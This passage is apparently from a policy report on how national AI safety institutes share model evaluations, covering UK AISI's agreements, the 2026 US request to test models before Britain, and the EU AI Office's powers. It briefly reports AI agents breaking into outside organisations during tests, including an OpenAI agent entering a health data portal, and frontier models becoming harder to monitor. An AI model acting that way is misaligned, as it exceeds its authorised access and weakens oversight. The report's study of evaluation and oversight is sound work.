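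Thurnherr has no separate category for vulnerabilities in a model, such as a jailbreak that still works. They belong with the most sensitive information under her two tests, since anyone who obtained one could misuse the model immediately. Yet a foreign hospital using the same model stays exposed until somebody tells it or fixes the problem. If the model is closed, an institute can tell the developer first and warn other countries after the repair. But the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so publishing the details may never be safe. A partial warning, such as advice not to connect the model to patient records, may be the best an institute can do.

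The framework is useful for sorting information, but its ratings are judgements, and Thurnherr gives no cases of leaks or of developers who stopped cooperating. She calls it provisional and says future work should divide the categories more finely. The framework also starts from British and American interests, so other countries' need for a warning counts only indirectly, through goodwill, common standards and help with research. An institute in Nairobi asking the same questions might choose to share more results.

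### What reaches a third country

UK AISI cannot always share what it knows, even with a government it trusts. Developers give it access voluntarily, and *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute's 2025 work benefited from non-public tools and details of safeguards. The institute's agreement with the United States allows sharing only in line with laws and contracts. If AISI broke a promise of confidentiality, the developer could give it less access next time, and AISI would lose more than the country receiving the information gained.

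National security also limits what these agreements cover. The agreement between Australia and Canada does not authorise the sharing of classified information, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes and can use that alliance's channels instead. Their cyber agencies were among those that issued the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, which told business leaders in June 2026 to act on AI-related cyber risk. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. The other six, including Kenya and Singapore, need separate arrangements, which may take years to establish between countries whose security services have rarely worked together.

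Shared information can also come with conditions on passing it to others. Australia and Canada expect each other to give reasonable notice before disclosing confidential material to a third party. This gives the original owner time to object but no formal veto.

If AISI found that an unreleased closed model could guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus, the developer would see the full transcripts. CAISI might receive the results, and Canada might receive a warning through the Five Eyes. Norway might hear in general terms that models had become more useful to amateur biologists. Kenya would probably read a public report after the release, and AISI might omit the biology from that report, as it did in 2024.

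Even if the developer fixed the problem before release, Kenya's institute would not know which requests to try in Kiswahili, so it could not easily check that the fix worked in that language. If the developer agreed, AISI could tell Kenya's institute which safeguard to test and let it write its own prompts.

### Forty-five links or ten

If every pair among *n* institutes signs its own agreement, they need

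*n*(*n* − 1)/2

agreements. Ten institutes need 45, and each has to manage nine. If they all deal with a common hub instead, they need ten, or nine if one of the institutes acts as the hub. An eleventh member would need ten new agreements under the first arrangement and one under the second.

Suppose each institute spends £20,000 a year on each of its agreements, which is about seven weeks of one employee's time at the £150,000 assumed earlier. With nine agreements, it would spend £180,000 a year. With a separate hub employing three staff, it would spend £20,000 on its agreement with the hub and £45,000 on its share of the hub's costs, or £65,000 in total. AISI could afford either sum, but for the small country with a £1 million reading team, nine agreements would use 18% of the budget.

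A hub is less suitable for sharing secrets. If each institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. A hub could send sensitive documents only to some members, but the others would then be excluded from part of the pool they had joined. The most workable arrangement is probably a common hub for methods and published results, with smaller groups for secrets. The Network and the Five Eyes already work roughly this way.

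In practice, AISI has become a hub. It coordinates the Network and has agreements with members and non-members, including a 2026 statement with Germany. Its partners gain a well-funded collaborator with good access to developers, but they have no vote on what it tests, and they would all lose if its access shrank. Their governments also do not always agree with the UK's on AI policy. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the UK did not join a call by 20 countries and the EU for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led that call, and Australia and Canada signed it.

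### Which small states get an agreement

Bilateral agreements can be quick. The British and American institutes were exchanging results on an unreleased model within three months of signing, and Australia secured its partnership before its institute was fully set up. Canada's experience shows, however, that cooperation can be slow even after a quick signing. When two teams work together regularly, each can also learn whether the other keeps secrets and admits mistakes, which is harder to judge in a meeting of ten.

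Norway, with fewer than six million people, is the best evidence that a small state can benefit from a bilateral agreement. But it is also one of the world's richest countries, a NATO ally and a source of clean energy for data centres. Its statement with the UK covers computing and defence as well as AI testing, so AISI's help is part of a wider exchange. Kenya has local knowledge that AISI lacks, but a poor country with no AI institute, no special data and no close security ties would have much less to offer in return.

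Demand for AISI's time is also growing. After it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it. She names France, Germany and Canada as partners in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If AISI spent seven weeks of one employee's time a year on each of 40 partner countries, it would need more than five people for that work. AISI could reasonably choose the partners that contributed most, but those are unlikely to be the countries that most need help.

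CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* argues that bilateral work is useful but limits the reach of safety efforts, while a larger group can divide research and avoid duplicating it. Small states could combine the two approaches by negotiating as a group. If eight neighbours signed one agreement with AISI, the institute would deal with one partner instead of eight, and the neighbours could share the cost of a liaison officer in London. They would first have to agree on who would receive the information and who would decide what to ask for.

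EU countries have handed some of these decisions to a common body, the AI Office. In the German-British Chamber of Industry and Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Germany's digital minister says the cooperation reflects the powers EU law gives to that office. Germany can exchange methods and staff with AISI, but it can't use a bilateral agreement to take over the AI Office's role.

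## The US request to test new models before Britain

AISI is useful to its partners largely because developers let it test models before release. In September 2026 that access became uncertain. Anthropic did not give AISI one of its newest models, and Politico then reported that the White House wanted US agencies to test new American models before British officials did. By mid-October a British minister had said that AISI was testing the latest models.

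### The American rules before September

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

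Ten days later, the US commerce secretary nonetheless ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to avoid problems in complying. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

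The US lifted the controls on 30 June. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and that the company was still coordinating with the government on access for others, including foreign partners.

### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered Fable 5.1 to all its customers and described Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with its full cyber and biology abilities. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this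 was the first time the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. But he added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The published extracts of the letter do not explain Anthropic's decision. British officials, speaking anonymously to the Financial Times, saw it as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

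Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked to justify the request, the official said "because they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

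A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources were anonymous. Neither company commented, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

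It is therefore uncertain whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company's announcement mentions only coordination with the government. It is also unclear which models the request covered. ITPro linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI could already use the public versions when the story appeared, but it lacked early access or a version with the safeguards off.

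The official's account could fit with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra if US agencies had tested that model first. The delay with Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain as a short wait for US testing, because American organisations were using the model for weeks while British testers had no access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he did not list every model, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the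 tests of a Google model do not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

The evidence for OpenAI is firmer. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI planned to test other companies' models later.

### Why money and skill did not secure access

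Neither AISI's large budget nor its earlier work on Mythos Preview got it Mythos 5.1.

The December tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. A US security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI could easily afford more runs, but it needed OpenAI's consent to test a version with its safeguards switched off.

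That consent depends in turn on the developer's home government, so a company may refuse AISI even if it values the institute's work. Anthropic would lose some useful criticism and some goodwill from the British government if it refused AISI, but refusing the US government would risk another order like the one in June. RUSI adds that American developers want government contracts, and that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable.

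A British law would only partly solve this. AISI works under voluntary agreements. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as EU law lets the AI Office demand it. But that condition would have little effect on a model offered only to Americans, and it could not cancel a US export order. Narayan acknowledged this weakness, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

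### What one refusal does to a pool

Suppose ten countries share the small evaluator from the earlier cost example, with fixed costs of £6 million a year and £0.2 million for each model. If it tests ten models, each evaluation costs £800,000. If developers refuse access to three of them, the fixed costs stay the same and each of the remaining seven evaluations costs about £1.06 million. The larger loss is that none of the ten governments gets results for those three models, even governments that Washington would have trusted with them.

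A second evaluator would help only if it had a separate route to the model. If two evaluators each faced a 10% chance of refusal, and the decisions were independent, both would miss a given model 1% of the time. But if a single US policy covered every foreign body, the chance of both being refused would stay at 10%. According to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1, so a second institute in Canada or Singapore would not have helped. A better backup would be an American body that had agreed in advance to share its findings, or an evaluator that could use a different country's law.

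Pooling might even make a refusal more likely. A government that fears leaks would probably rather give access to one British institute than to an evaluator that reports to nine other governments.

### American security and foreign warnings

The US has a reasonable case for testing first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers every system that has those flaws, and each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. A head start gives US agencies time to repair their systems, and the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. There was also evidence that the danger was real. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

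AISI is probably a small part of that risk, since its testers usually don't hold a copy of the model. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, the companies are better targets for thieves than AISI is. AISI's test findings are more sensitive, since a list of unpatched flaws would help an attacker immediately, but this is a stronger reason to restrict the findings than to keep the model from trusted testers.

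Partner countries need early warning because British and Kenyan hospitals often run the same software as American ones. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers used AISI's findings to warn companies eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If AISI had not had access to the model, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the danger or wait for American test results.

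Mythos 5.1 was a less urgent case in one respect, because criminals could not simply sign up for it. But anyone could buy Fable 5.1, which had the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards kept buyers from using them.

A short delay before release would do partners little harm. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16% in 30 days. A delay that lasts beyond the release does much more harm, because attackers can start using the model before foreign governments understand it. The fairest arrangement would give the US a fixed head start and then give its allies time to test before the public gets the model. The June order caps the American head start at 30 days but does not guarantee any other country time to test before release.

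Partners like Britain also can't check whether a delay is for security reasons, such as urgent repairs, or for commercial advantage. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Substitutes for early access

An institute without early access can test the released product, test open-weight models or ask for American results.

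| Substitute | What it can still show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing after release | How the product and its safeguards work for ordinary users | The chance to fix faults before release, the model's full abilities, and any model without a public version |
| Testing open-weight models | What anyone can do without a developer's permission | The newest closed models and their safeguards |
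| Receiving US results | The dangers that US agencies found, perhaps before release | Local questions, a second opinion and whatever the US withholds |

**Testing after release** would have given AISI access to Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1. According to TechSpot, Fable's safeguards also block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. Outsiders could still usefully test whether those safeguards stop dangerous requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. RUSI also warns against treating early access as better in itself, because tests before release show only part of how a model will perform in real use. An institute with early access should therefore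 test again after release.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two of the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. At the 4.7-month doubling time, the current gap means the newest closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the two open models can.

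Because of that lag, an institute can miss a large change in capability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fault in the range gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and no human defenders opposed them, but the difference between the models is still striking. An institute that tested only models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level would have found no successful attack.

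Tests of closed models can also give advance notice of what open ones will be able to do. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap between closed and open models stays the same, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities could appear between January and April 2027. Criminals could then remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. A country that had read AISI's December report would have at least a month to prepare for this, rather than learning of the danger from open-weight results when it arrived.

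**American results** would be the cheapest substitute and might arrive earliest, but the US would control both what was tested and what was reported. The June order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention allied governments. A government relying on American results would also lack the kind of second opinion that exposed the uncertainty in the 2024 tests of o1.

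A partner could recover some influence by writing its own tasks and asking CAISI to run them. Kenya, for example, could send tasks about mobile-payment fraud in Kiswahili and receive scores and transcripts without needing access to the model. The partner would have to reveal its tasks to CAISI and trust it to use good settings. CAISI would have to find staff time for these requests within its small budget.

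## The European Union's single evaluator for its member states

Of the existing arrangements, the EU's is the closest to a common evaluator. Its AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the frontier evaluator for all 27 member states, and the common EU budget pays for it. Small members such as Malta, with fewer than 600,000 people, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million, therefore don't have to build their own. Unlike AISI, the Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

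### The Commission's powers over models

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, while a system is a product built with a model, such as a hospital's chatbot. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, so OpenAI deals with one regulator on those rules instead of 27.

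All these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

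The AI Office usually begins with a request for documents and information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate an advanced model to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has one representative, but under the European Commission's *Article 92* it does not need the Board's approval.

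*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can demand. Depending on the purpose of the test, this can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how fast the connection must be. It can also make the company switch off logs of the Commission's activity where necessary to protect the evaluation, since the logs could reveal the test questions.

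After an evaluation, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

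### Experts and laboratories that members can use

In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that can lead to an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

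Article 69 lets member states call on these experts to support national enforcement, though the states may have to pay fees. This turns part of a fixed cost into a variable one. If a virologist charged €1,000 a day, Estonia could hire one for ten days for €10,000 instead of employing one all year.

Article 84 provides for "Union AI testing support structures", organisations that the Commission designates to test AI products and give independent technical advice. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can ask them for help. These structures are likely to be most useful for AI systems, which remain largely a national responsibility.

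### A case from Estonia

Suppose an Estonian company has built a hospital chatbot on a large American model. A tester finds that the chatbot refuses to explain in English how to grow a dangerous virus but gives detailed instructions in Estonian. The risk extends beyond Estonia, because anyone can have a question translated into Estonian.

| Step | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the instructions would work | Estonian authority, with panel experts if needed | Estonia, including any expert fees |
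| Ask for action on the model | Estonian authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers | Estonia |
| Request the developer's own test results | AI Office | EU budget |
| Consult the other member states | AI Office, through the Board | Mostly the EU budget |
| Test the model | AI Office or independent experts it appoints | EU budget |
| Order a repair, restriction or recall | Commission | Developer, for the repair |

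If Estonia used a month of staff time and ten days of expert advice, its share of the work would cost about €22,500. This assumes an employee costs €150,000 a year.

Estonia can start the process but can't decide the outcome. If the Commission chose not to test the model, Estonia could still act against the chatbot, because a local company built it. But if the American developer had itself sold the chatbot, the AI Office would be responsible for both the chatbot and the model. Article 92 does not give Estonia a role in the test or a right to see the full results. The AI Office would still be wise to involve Estonia, since Estonian testers could write better prompts in Estonian.

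Speed may also be a problem. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the AI Office could consult the Board only at meetings, Estonia might have to wait more than three months for a test, but the Office could presumably consult members in writing between meetings. A developer also has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it, though the Commission can take interim measures sooner.

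### Staff, budget and contracts

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

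The safety unit is therefore nearly twice the size of the 20-person evaluator in the earlier cost example, but it also has to check whether companies follow the law. If its 38 staff split their time equally among the five main types of risk the Commission lists, each type would get the work of fewer than eight people.

The Office's initial €46.5 million came from existing EU budgets, according to CFG, and the Commission does not appear to publish a separate annual budget for the Office comparable with AISI's. A rough estimate of what a small member such as Malta would pay is still possible. At €150,000 per person, 145 staff would cost about €22 million a year. Member states contribute to the EU budget largely in proportion to their national income, and Malta's economy is about 0.13% of the EU's. Its share would be around €28,000, less than a fifth of the cost of one employee. Even if computing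 and contracts tripled the total, Malta would pay less than €90,000.

If the 27 countries split the bill equally, Malta would pay more than €800,000 for the same staff. Funding the work from the EU budget therefore removes one of the main obstacles to small countries joining a pooled effort.

The Commission also buys evaluation work from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety worth about €9 million in total, in six lots. Five of these covered risk modelling and tests for different dangers:

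- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber-attacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider harms to society

The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The whole tender was worth about an eighth of AISI's budget for 2025/26, so it could fund useful tests and expertise but not a second institute.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

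The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

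Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The companies had voluntarily supplied documents that the Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed over whether the AI Act covered the incidents. Both occurred in the companies' own tests, so the outcome may affect how far the Office can investigate dangers before a product reaches customers.

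In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

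By then the Office had not published an evaluation or announced a fine under its new powers. It may have good reason to begin with questions, because it can test for compliance only if the documents are insufficient. But it doesn't have to wait for documents when it investigates a systemic risk, and two companies' agents had already attacked outside organisations. The first four months are therefore evidence that the Office can compel companies to answer, but not yet that it can test a frontier model well, though it had some earlier practice from the July 2025 joint exercise.

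The EU's most important access to models so far has gone to a different body, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had first proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but negotiations over its type and scope took months, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated them. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

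Clubic presents the tests as an early use of the AI Act, but a Commission spokesperson attributed them to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Like AISI, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission would have had a weak legal case for demanding a model offered only to Americans, because the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market.

### The work left to national authorities

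Small member states still have considerable work, because national authorities enforce the bans on especially harmful uses of AI, such as systems that exploit vulnerable people, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The AI Office is responsible for the main exceptions, which are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved many of these systems from national authorities to the Office. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it planned to hire 53 more people for this and other central work, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

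Member states will have more work when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. These rules cover uses such as recruitment and border control. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 70 requires each country to give its authorities enough money and staff with knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. This cost is indivisible. If five people, one for each subject, were enough, they would cost €750,000 a year at the rate assumed above, or about €1.30 per inhabitant in Malta and less than one cent in Germany. Malta would probably combine roles or use existing regulators, and its staff could ask the scientific panel for help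 with difficult cases.

There is little published evidence on how smaller members are coping. The Commission has said that effective enforcement will depend on states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources, which suggests it was not confident that all of them had done so. At the Board's November meeting, governments compared their experiences with market surveillance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Such exchanges can help a small authority avoid repeating others' mistakes. The Act also allows countries to run a sandbox jointly, so Estonia could share one with Latvia and Lithuania.

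### Objections and the Commission's replies

The AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, blamed low pay, months-long recruitment, a requirement for EU citizenship and pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries were about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while leading AI companies could pay technical staff millions. At least two employees had left for AISI that year. The Office had more than 125 staff at the time and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, but by July 2026 its staff had grown by only about 20. It appointed a lead scientific adviser around August 2026, some 20 months after applications closed.

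The Commission has responded by proposing 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. That would bring the compliance and safety teams to 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, argues that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That focus makes sense for small member states too, since the worst failures would probably affect all of them.

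Relying on contractors creates a different problem, because few organisations can test frontier models and many of them gain their experience by working for developers. Before the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they share staff, owners or resources with the developer. A strict reading of this rule could exclude some of the best evaluators, while a loose one would make their independence less convincing. Contractors can also take their skills elsewhere when funding ends. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can check the most advanced models without relying only on what companies tell it.

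Access alone may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices. Companies could still make the choices but would have to disclose them. This would cost little compared with new tests and would help small states interpret the results. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

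The Office is also further from intelligence agencies than AISI is. EU countries have kept control of national security and run their own intelligence services. To model a realistic cyber-attack, the Office may need secrets from several governments, each of which can refuse to share them. When asked about the Commission's capacity, Virkkunen pointed to support from ENISA. That agency has expertise in cybersecurity but can't fully replace an intelligence service. A member state with good intelligence might therefore learn of a danger before the Office does and have no legal duty to explain how it knows.

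A single decision-maker helps small states in disputes with powerful companies and governments. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Estonia would find such a threat much harder to resist alone. But if the Commission gave in to American pressure and didn't act against a model, no national authority could use the same powers in its place. A technical error could also affect all 27 countries, since they may rely on one test.

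A member can't withdraw from the arrangement without leaving the EU, so the Office is less vulnerable to a sudden loss of partners than the Network or AISI's bilateral agreements. Its growth still depends on each year's EU budget.

Countries outside the Union would probably benefit if the Commission made a developer fix a dangerous fault. But a non-member such as Kenya cannot call on the panel's experts, take a seat on the Board or ask the Commission to use its powers. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may eventually gain more access, because they adopt many EU laws through the European Economic Area.

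Other groups of states could copy the shared staff and the income-based contributions. The power to demand access would be harder to copy because it depends on shared legislation and on a market of about 450 million people that developers do not want to lose.

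## How countries accept each other's tests of chemicals and IT products

The AI Office can test for 27 countries because they share laws, a budget and a market. Countries without those ties can still avoid repeating each other's work through mutual recognition, and two systems have done this for decades. Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) covers safety tests of chemicals. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) covers security certificates for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Both rely on common rules and on checks that testers follow them, rather than on a central laboratory.

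### Common methods and inspected laboratories for chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators how toxic it is. If every country required its own tests, the company would pay several times for the same information. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, decided in 1981 that its members must accept each other's test data. They must do so when the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines, which describe how to do each test, and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work, so that an outsider can later reconstruct what it did. The OECD says such a decision legally binds every member that does not abstain when its Council adopts it.

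OECD members also needed a reason to trust laboratories abroad. In 1989 they agreed that each country would inspect its test facilities and audit individual studies. A Government of Canada document explains that members have to accept a country's data only if it has an authority that does this monitoring. The OECD evaluates these authorities, and members need not accept data from a country whose authority has not passed, even if that country belongs to the OECD.

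Countries must accept the test data, but each still makes its own decision about the product. Two governments can read the same toxicity study of a pesticide and reach different conclusions, perhaps because farmers in one country spray it by hand. A small state therefore gives up the right to demand a second test but can still ban the product.

Countries outside the OECD can join in stages under a 1997 procedure. According to the OECD, a candidate begins as a "provisional adherent", which must accept other countries' data before they have to accept its own. Meanwhile it sets up an inspection programme, attends training and observes evaluations in other countries. Three experts then visit to assess its inspectors. If the OECD's working group approves, the Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and obligations as OECD members. Argentina, Brazil, India,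 Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have completed the process. When Thailand did so in 2020, its data became acceptable in all 44 countries then in the system, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020).

Recognition can also be partial. If a country's inspectors cover pesticides but not cosmetics, the others have to accept only its pesticide data.

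### How the OECD calculates the savings

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme saves more than €309 million a year, nearly all of it because MAD spares companies from repeating tests. For *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, the OECD surveyed governments and three industries in April 2018, then compared the existing system with a hypothetical one in which each region of the world had developed slightly different methods.

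Pesticides account for about two thirds of the savings. The calculation for them amounts to

*N* × *C* × (*r* − 1) × *p*,

where *N* is the number of new pesticides a year, *C* the cost of testing one, *r* the number of regions where companies sell it, and *p* the share of foreign test data that each further region would refuse. With 11 pesticides, €21.5 million per pesticide, 3.5 regions and a refusal rate of 35%, the saving is €207 million. Similar calculations gave €61 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and €45 million for new industrial chemicals. A few smaller items brought the total to €318 million, from which the OECD subtracted €8.4 million in costs.

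The refusal rate is the weakest number in this calculation because the OECD took it from surveys of the industries that benefit from the system. The OECD considers the rate conservative, since countries would probably refuse more data produced by unfamiliar methods. If the rate were only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million, still seven times the stated cost of the whole programme. But that cost covers only the secretariat and national delegates' time and travel, not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories.

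The OECD's estimates rose from about €90 million in 1998 to €177 million in 2010 and €309 million in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Nearly half of the last increase came from adding biocides, which the OECD had not counted before.

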